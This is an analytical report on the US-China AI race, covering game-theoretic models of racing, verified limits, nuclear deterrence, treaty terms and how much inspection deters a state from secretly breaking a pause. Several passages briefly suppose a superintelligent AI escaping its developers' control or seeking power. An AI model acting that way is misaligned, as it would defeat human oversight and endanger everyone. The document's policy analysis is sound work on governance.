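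Observation is harder for a leader to accept. Suppose inspectors' findings helped the follower steal or interfere with the leader's work, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent. The risk of catastrophe would have to fall from 40 to about 33 per cent to compensate, before counting the cost of inspections. But observation does not itself restrict either side's work, so the reduction would have to come from governments taking fewer risks once they could see that the other side was not about to win. A leader that expected to win would probably decline, while one that expected its lead to fade would lose little by accepting.

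A leader cannot win while a verified limit is in force, so the refusal threshold applies in full. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning could sensibly accept notification but refuse a limit.

The value of restraint also depends on the terms of the limit. Gan's example gives the leader only half the control under restraint, which is pessimistic if the limit preserves a real advantage. If the leader kept 70 per cent, restraint would be worth 3.22 before monitoring costs, slightly more than even an unanswered advance.

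### The case for refusing

Advocates of racing start from how much the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it, and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of American primacy after the Soviet collapse. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some of these advocates want more from winning than American safety. Mateusz treats the belief that American dominance would be good in itself as a separate claim, since someone could reject it and still think the United States could achieve dominance.

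The second reason is distrust of the rival. The Soviet Union blatantly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, as Brundage notes, and racing advocates commonly say that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, a leader that pauses will do so alone.

The leader may also fear giving up a winning position. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a leading nation has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the laggard, and that traditional arms control has worked only where it burdened all sides equally. A leader that stops gives the follower time to catch up, and the leader may be unable to regain its position if the agreement later collapses.

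A leader could reason this way even if it thought AI was dangerous. A Lowy Institute article describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand the danger, but each fears the other's success more.

The second and third reasons are in some tension. If a cheating follower could quickly catch up, the leader was not so close to winning, and if it couldn't, cheating matters less. A leader can accept both reasons only if it thinks its lead is safe while it keeps advancing but unsafe once it stops. That is plausible if AI is rapidly improving itself, but it needs separate evidence. Pimpale's point about incentives also fails if the leader gains something from restraint, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

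### RAND's game of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a country benefits from accelerating. In this game, developed for RAND, two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, and the other will receive B.

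Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

Acceleration is the best choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first adds. If, for illustration, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high cost.

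| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, although both would prefer the baseline, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country will keep to the baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to. The researchers call this a coordination game, with the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

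Mutual acceleration is stable even at the higher value of c because c does not rise when the second country also accelerates. Once its rival has accelerated, a country already faces the danger, and holding back would only lower its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Gan's payoffs include this added risk, but a state in Gan's example still prefers racing to waiting when its rival races.

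In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. It becomes harder near the end of the race, when a leader may also be most confident of winning.

In this game, one country wins even if both keep to the baseline, so the agreement it represents is closer to a shared safety standard than to a pause. Suppose the countries were not identical, and one would finish first 80 per cent of the time at equal pace. Accelerating could raise its chance by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth 1.6 with the numbers above. It would hold back if c were higher than that and it trusted its rival to do the same. A comfortable lead can therefore make a state more willing to accept safety standards but less willing to pause.

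### Does the race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that each of the dangers of a race follows from these assumptions.

The first danger is war. If the rival sees that it is about to lose its security permanently, it has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes the project. It might prefer to steal the technology, but then the leader would lose much of its lead. Better protection against theft would leave the rival with fewer alternatives to force.

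Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the leader has little need to race against it. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is hard for a project of that size. Or the rival might think it could win, which implies a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

The second danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat every other military would also threaten the state that built it. Since a decisive advantage depends on very rapid improvement, the developers would have little time to learn how to control the AI. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the government.

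In terms of the refusal threshold, all three dangers lower M. They also make verification easier, because a state that fears the race will accept some risk that its rival is cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race. If only one races, their text implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table reverses these two payoffs. Using the text's figures, restraint is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to comply.

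They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would race. Monitoring could reverse that decision without making China's restraint certain, if it cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10 per cent.

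A leader might doubt the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Suppose a leader using Gan's payoffs thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent whether states raced or paused. If monitoring were free, it would refuse a limit if its chance of winning were above 33 per cent. If monitoring had the cost assumed earlier, it would refuse whatever its chance of winning, because inspections would cost more than restraint saved.

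The leader has to estimate how much extra risk racing adds, rather than the total risk from AI. Doubt that racing adds any matters a great deal to the decision, but it is hard to justify being confident that it adds none. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it makes such confidence difficult.

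The danger of war depends on what the follower believes, not on the leader's view of control. Rendall and colleagues observe that the complacency that leads governments to neglect rogue AI may also make preventive war less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work, unless that rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate. A leader might therefore expect to be safe from attack until late in the race.

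The prospect of concentrated power may not deter the leader either, if the people deciding whether to race expect to hold that power. Katzke and Futerman argue well against racing out of fear, but their argument is much weaker against a government that wants dominance more than security.

### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear weapons?

How much a leader would win depends largely on whether its rival's nuclear forces could still deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two possibilities. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could widely subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still constrain it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy.

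Fearon, in Perry World House's volume, expects deterrence to survive because nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

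To escape this constraint, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together, and nobody could test the whole sequence in advance. The rival could also add decoys and, if missile defences improved, hide weapons at sea or smuggle them into the leader's territory. Fearon concedes that AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would be a different matter.

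Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose its cities. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's output if it listed the locations of all of China's weapons as certain. A leader could be able to disarm its rival but not trust that ability enough to act.

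Pimpale thinks that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. On this view, nuclear forces have been safe more because countering them is expensive than because it is physically impossible. AI that automated engineering could cut the price of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, and the follower could not afford to keep up.

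The cost figures do not quite support this. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. Defence becomes a bargain only when the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the two prices equal.

Pimpale's evidence comes from two launch companies, where research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components, and Pimpale argues that automated engineering would make many components much cheaper.

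Time is a more serious problem for Fearon's side, because decoys and new submarines protect a rival only if it can deploy them before the leader is ready to strike. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that governments generally take a very long time to modify strategic systems, and that AI might find weaknesses faster than governments can fix them. Lalwani likewise says a very fast takeoff could change the calculation.

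But a leader needs time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its Golden Dome missile defence was three years, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project. It concludes that deterrence mainly gives rivals time. China, which has its own AI industry, could use that time to strengthen its forces, and an American lead would probably not overcome them. Russia has almost no capacity to compete in AI, so its weapons might only postpone its decline.

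This middle position is the most convincing for a lead of months over China. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to turn a software advantage into thousands of working machines before China responded, and then risk its own cities on how well they performed.

Suppose China's surviving weapons let it keep a quarter of strategic control even after the United States won the race. With Gan's payoffs and the risk of a full race, M would fall from 2.2 to 1.6. The United States would then do better to accept a verified limit, however likely it was to win, even after accounting for the burden of monitoring. A leader that thought racing no more dangerous than pausing would still refuse, because it would see too little benefit in restraint to outweigh the burden of inspections.

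## How doubt about the lead's duration changes the choice

A leader would expect to revise its estimate of p, its chance of a durable lead, as new models appeared and it learned more about its rival. The refusal threshold leaves this out because it compares a single estimate of p with the value of an agreement. This doubt can lead it to sign or to delay, depending on what it expects to learn and what agreement it could still get afterwards.

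### Reasons to sign while unsure

A leader that suspects its lead will fade can use its present strength to get terms it could not get later. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry applies this reasoning to American alliances in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*. He argues that a dominant state accepts limits on its power, and in exchange weaker states join institutions that will still bind them after it has declined. The larger the dominant state's advantage, the more restraint it can offer, and the more the others want protection from being dominated or abandoned.

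An AI leader eight months ahead could offer to admit inspectors if the follower did the same, and its own inspectors would still be in place if the follower overtook it. A leader that waited until the two were level would have less to offer. The early deal would protect the leader only if the follower kept admitting inspectors once it was ahead. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better than other states at making binding commitments that others find credible, so the argument applies only partly to the United States and China.

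Doubt can also help both sides at once. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, describes how states negotiate general rules without knowing how the rules will later affect them. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", a state has reason to prefer rules it could accept whatever position it ends up in.

Suppose a rule requires whichever state is ahead to give notice before a very large training run. The rule costs the state that is ahead 3 and is worth 5 to the state that is behind. A state that thinks it will be ahead with probability q values the rule at

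5(1 − q) − 3q = 5 − 8q,

so it accepts if q is below 62.5 per cent. If the two states agree that their chances are even, each values the rule at 1 and both sign. If they agree that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of being ahead, that state values the rule at −1.4 and refuses, while the other values it at 3.4.

The United States and China both know who is ahead now, so they would have little doubt about who would be ahead under a rule lasting a year or two. They would be less sure if the rule lasted ten or twenty years.

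### What a leader gains by waiting

Despite these reasons to sign, a leader that will soon learn whether its lead is durable may do better to wait. The payoffs that best fitted an open refusal when monitoring is costly were about 1.64 for mutual restraint (C), 2.2 for a win (M) and 1.0 for continued rivalry (R), which gave a refusal threshold of 53 per cent. A leader that puts its chance of a durable lead at 40 per cent is below that threshold, so it should sign a verified limit if today is its only opportunity.

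Now suppose that the leader can race for another year and will then know whether its lead is durable. If it is, the leader refuses the limit and wins. If it is not, the leader asks for the same agreement, and the follower accepts with probability s. Waiting is worth

pM + (1 − p)[sC + (1 − s)R].

If the probability that the follower will accept next year, s, is 90 per cent, waiting is worth 1.83 and signing now is worth 1.64, so the leader waits. If s falls to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, waiting is worth only 1.60, so the leader signs. The leader switches from waiting to signing when s falls below about 42 per cent.

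Waiting is attractive because the leader keeps the chance of winning and gives up little if its lead proves temporary. With s at 90 per cent, the leader should wait whenever it thinks its chance of a durable lead is above about 10 per cent, far below the 53 per cent that would justify refusing for good. A government that sincerely intends to sign could delay for years on these grounds.

The example makes delay look better than it is. The leader comes back to ask for an agreement only after learning that its lead is fading, and the follower will probably have noticed this too. The follower may then want better terms, or may prefer to overtake the leader first. So s is likely to be lowest when the leader needs it to be high.

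A year of racing is also dangerous. The payoffs for winning and for continued rivalry already include the risk of a full race, but the payoff for signing next year does not include the risk of racing until then. If that year carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the advantage of waiting would shrink from 0.19 to 0.04, even with s at 90 per cent.

Finally, a year may not be long enough to settle whether the lead is durable. Suppose the evidence points the right way only 60 per cent of the time, whether the lead is durable or not. A leader that starts with a 40 per cent estimate that its lead is durable, and then sees evidence that it is, should raise that estimate to 50 per cent. This is still below the threshold, so the leader would sign whatever the evidence showed and gains nothing by waiting for it. With these payoffs, the evidence must be right more than about 63 per cent of the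 time to change the leader's choice. Public tests of AI models may well be less accurate than that, since they miss unreleased models.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The analysis so far has assumed that the two governments agree about the leader's chances. They may disagree, because the same facts support different forecasts. Washington could see America's advantage in computing capacity as the start of a runaway lead, while Beijing could see the steady seven-month lag as proof that leads fade.

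In the example of the notice rule, suppose each state thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be ahead. Each values the rule at −0.6 and refuses to sign. The two estimates add up to 140 per cent, so at least one is wrong, but each government can believe the other is mistaken. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism. If each state instead thought it was only 30 per cent likely to be ahead, both would value the rule at 2.6 and sign.

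A shared fear of losing is a less reliable basis for a verified limit than for a notice rule. A state that fears losing will welcome a limit if it trusts the inspections, but otherwise the fear is a reason to race harder.

Better information could correct mutual optimism without producing an agreement. If inspections showed that the leader had an 80 per cent chance of staying ahead, the follower would start to want the rule, and the leader would become more certain that it did not want it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a similar pattern in the 1930s. Britain and France did not know at first how much Hitler wanted, so they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War became more likely as that uncertainty fell, because Britain became convinced that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than accommodate.

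### Large, fast and hidden shifts in power

Powell also derives a condition for when a shift in power will defeat bargaining even between fully informed states. State 1 is rising. Let F₁ and F₂ be what each state could secure by fighting, added up over all future periods, and let B be the total value of what they are dividing over the same periods. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

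δF₁(next period) − F₁(now) > B − [F₁(now) + F₂(now)].

The left-hand side is how much state 1's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting, which is all they have to bargain with. When the shift is larger than the saving, state 1 can't credibly promise enough to keep state 2 from fighting.

In Powell's model of preventive war, if states care a great deal about the future, the condition for war reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's probability of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is enough, because Δ cannot exceed 100 percentage points. A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy more than half, so under this condition China has little reason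 to attack the United States openly. The condition is easier to meet if the follower thinks it can stop the leader without destroying much, for example by sabotaging data centres.

Speed matters because the condition applies to each period separately. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining would fail if a rise of 40 percentage points came all at once. If the same rise were spread evenly over ten periods, each step would be four points, and the states could adjust their terms after each one. A lead that grows over a decade is therefore easier to negotiate about than one that grows as much within months.

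Powell's rising state grows stronger whatever it decides, but an AI lead depends on investments that a government can choose and conceal. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies shifts of this kind. When a rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. When the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to invest in secret, so that its rival learns of its new power too late to prevent it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

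This is a strong argument for observation, but mainly for the follower. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency keeps the peace by letting the rival effectively veto large advances, and a leader that hopes to win wants to avoid that veto. Observation of AI would also fall well short of perfect transparency, because inspectors can count chips but would find it much harder to detect an algorithm that made each chip several times as productive.

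### What race models find about information

A different group of models measures how knowing a rival's progress affects the chance of a disaster in a race, rather than the chance of an agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to its rival, so e measures hostility. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

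With two teams, the winner's safety level depends as follows on what the teams know, up to a maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, it is μ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it is x/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, it is the gap between them divided by e.

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster. A high μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

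| Hostility (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge when ability matters most, because the winner takes large risks whenever it knows its rival is close behind. Under private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which happens less often. In the third row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because halving hostility doubles the winner's safety under public knowledge but raises it by only a third under private knowledge.

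Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. State 1's probability of winning depends on the two states' scores, k₁ and k₂, and on how decisive the race is, m:

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when m is 20. A state therefore gains little by cutting corners in the first race and a lot in the second.

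Private knowledge is still never safer than complete ignorance, but whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on m. In the researchers' main simulation, with hostility at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low m, luck matters a great deal, so two states that know they are level also know that recklessness will not help either of them much, whereas at high m, the same knowledge leads each to cut safety to get ahead of the other.

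Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap". By 1957, the US Air Force privately thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. Their example of dangerous openness is Sputnik, which showed the world in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The examples are suggestive, but building extra missiles is different from neglecting safety, and a model that predicts that both secrecy and openness can be dangerous can fit most races.

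For AI, much depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high once researchers know which methods work. They warned against hype about rapid progress in language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That advice now looks wrong. Moonshot built Kimi K3 by scaling up known methods, which looks like the predictable kind of research that makes a race decisive. If so, openness about capabilities is riskier now than when they wrote, at least between hostile states that are close together in the race.

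### When monitoring makes refusal look safe

These results imply that starting with observation could make it harder to move on to a verified limit. Observation gives the leader a better estimate of its own prospects, and if that estimate goes up, the leader may be less willing to accept a limit.

The leader in the earlier example puts the chance of a durable lead at 40 per cent and would refuse a limit only if that chance were above 53 per cent. If it had to decide today, it would sign. If it could first observe for a year, its estimate would be equally likely to rise to 70 per cent or fall to 10 per cent. It would refuse the limit if the estimate rose and sign if it fell, so the chance that it signs would drop from certainty to one half. The leader expects 1.74 from observing first and 1.64 from signing immediately, so it should insist on observing first if it can.

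The follower should resist inspection for the same reason, unless it expects inspectors to find that it is closer behind than the leader thinks. But refusing may also reveal its weakness, because the leader can reasonably doubt that a strong rival would hide its strength.

A wide gap may not be bad for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes full precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a follower that is not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that refuses a limit because it knows it is far ahead might therefore run a more careful programme than one that fears losing.

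A wide gap may still make agreement harder. *The IAEA Solution*, which presents another model from the same centre, finds that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far enough ahead has little need to bargain. The follower may learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose for good, and under Powell's condition it would then have a reason to act while it can. So there is a case for signing the limit before the inspectors report, while both sides are still unsure what they will find.

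### Terms for an agreement under doubt

If states sign before they know who will benefit, they need terms for what happens when they find out. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models agreements whose effects states learn only by trying them. The less sure states are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more they want a fixed term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes this arrangement less attractive because states learn less from the trial period. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* later tested similar predictions on a random sample of treaties and found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater.

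Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, states could not tell how it would affect their security, their civilian nuclear industries or European integration. They agreed to a 25-year term with regular review conferences. By 1995 many of these doubts had been settled, and they extended the treaty indefinitely.

An AI agreement would combine great uncertainty with a lot of noise. A more troublesome difference from Koremenos's model is that states in the model renegotiate to take account of what they have learned, but not of changes in bargaining power. In an AI agreement, the main thing a state might learn is that it has become much stronger or weaker than it thought. The stronger state could then use renegotiation to demand more.

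Finke proposes a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice.

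Finke based the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. It is meant to let signatories stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The period is short compared with those in earlier treaties, such as the six months in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because states have disputed such withdrawals before, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

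Finke notes a drawback of fixed terms, which is that companies can spend the last months preparing to race if they expect the parties not to renew. A five-year term also leaves the parties less uncertain about their future positions than a twenty-year term would. Powell's condition implies that frequent reviews help, because they divide a large shift in power into smaller ones that the parties can adjust to. They would not help if AI improved itself so quickly that most of the shift happened between two reviews.

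An exit clause can reduce the leader's reasons to delay. If the leader with a 40 per cent chance of a durable lead could sign now and leave on learning that its lead was durable, the agreement would be worth 1.86 to it. It expects only 1.83 from waiting, because the agreement may no longer be available later. In practice, the clause would be worth less than this, because a leader learns whether its lead is durable by continuing to race, which a verified limit would prevent.

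Easy exit benefits the leader partly by leaving the follower less protected. A follower eight months behind would get four months' notice that the leader was about to pull away, just when it most needed the limit to hold. A longer notice period would protect the follower better but make the leader less willing to sign.

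## How much warning time an arrangement needs

Four months' notice protects a follower only if the follower can do something useful in that time. Arms control negotiators have long judged warnings by whether the state that receives one can still act on it.

### Timely warning in nuclear agreements

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb. Breakout time here is how long Iran would need to produce roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts it at two to three months under the interim restrictions of November 2013 and at twelve months under the full deal. Turning the uranium into a weapon would take more time, so the time available for a response was longer than twelve months.

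Limits on Iran's centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stockpile created the extra nine or ten months. The inspectors' job was to make sure that other governments learned of a breakout near its start, so that they could use that time.

When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, the White House complained that it at best delayed Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons. The twelve-month standard was meant to provide that delay, but the delay lasted only as long as the deal's limits did. By December 2020, breakout time was back to about three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

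The United States faced a different version of the problem in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the Soviet Union. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment that distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had called the collection of information "monitoring" and the judgement about significance and response "verification".

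In 1989, the American negotiating position required inspectors to detect virtually any cheating on some missile limits. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Scowcroft, 1989) forwarded to President Bush a staff paper that questioned this standard. Near-perfect verification would be expensive, would open American facilities to dangerous levels of Soviet intelligence collection, and would still miss some cheating. The alternative was to detect cheating large enough to give the Soviet Union an important military advantage, and to detect it early enough for the United States to react.

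The staff paper illustrates the difference with 500 hidden weapons, which probably don't matter if each side has 10,000 but might if each side has 1,000. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reported that the Joint Staff thought the uncertainties in monitoring START had low military significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes much the same test, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

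An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the 25 kilograms, a point at which a secret programme has gone too far for the other side to counter. Gan places that point where a follower that cheats during a pause passes the level at which the leader stopped.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

In Gan's model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a share, δ, of whatever gap remains between the two countries. If the leader halts, the gap G therefore shrinks each month by

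a + δG.

Diffusion slows down as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to copy. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and u is the ratio, at that moment, of the follower's gains from diffusion to its gains from its own research.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

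(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

When u is about 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months. Under the formula, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months, by which time it has slowed to about 60 per cent of its starting speed. The second half takes more than eight months.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. He then calculated that, for both to be true, the follower must get 94 per cent of its progress from diffusion if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six and 58 per cent if it is eight. A fuller version of the model, in which AI speeds up research and computing power grows, gives 81 per cent for a six-month lead.

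Nobody has measured what share of the work China does itself, which is essentially what tilmanr and Schaeffer wanted to know. If China did all of it, a six-month American lead would provide at most six months.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, so the leader stays ahead as long as ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, a is only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader could therefore stay ahead while using less than 1 per cent of its computing power to improve its AI. But the gap would shrink to almost nothing, leaving the leader almost no time to respond if the follower did something unexpected.

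### The least monitoring that deters, and the most that states will pay for

Now suppose that both countries have paused. Gan asks how likely timely detection has to be to stop the follower from secretly restarting.

In the model, monitoring turns up evidence of a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. Over a response window of w months, the chance that it finds nothing is e^(−mw). With the same payoffs as in the refusal threshold, a cheater that escapes detection for that long gets M. If the other side catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets R, whereas complying gives it C. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

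e^(−mw) × (M − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms turns this into a minimum level of monitoring:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(M − R)/(C − R)].

The quantity ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's payoffs of 3.2 for M, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for R, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring also costs each country η for every unit of m. A country will join only if restraint, after paying for monitoring, is still better than an open race, which sets a maximum:

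m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the most monitoring either country will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. The minimum and maximum are equal at the critical window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up faster than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would be a greater burden than the agreement is worth.

At the start of the pause, the window is twelve months and the minimum is 0.0319 findings per month. This standard is surprisingly low. Inspectors would wait an average of 31 months before finding anything, and they would have only a 32 per cent chance of detecting a secret advance within the window. The follower is nevertheless indifferent between cheating and complying, because the 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7 is offset by the 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5.

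This works only if the leader would restart the race after catching the follower advancing. With Gan's payoffs it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting while the follower advances is worth 0.6.

A defence ministry might still find a 68 per cent chance of failing to detect a breakout in time unacceptable. To cut that to 10 per cent with a twelve-month window, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula this would cost each of them about 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from restraint. Even if they spent that entire gain on monitoring, they would fail to detect a breakout in time 51 per cent of the time. The agreement therefore depends on the rival weighing the odds roughly as Gan assumes. A government that wanted control more than that, or thought inspectors less competent than they were, could cheat and would probably succeed.

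### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so the speed at which they could improve their AI doubles every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts with the same level of AI as one that cheats early, but can improve it much faster.

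| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed to deter (findings per month) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country. Restraint is still worth slightly more at month 18, but cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. By month 24, both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

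An inspection standard that is good enough at the start of a pause can therefore become inadequate later. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough on the first day, when the follower needs twelve months to catch up. A year later they are too slow, because the follower needs only 8.61 months.

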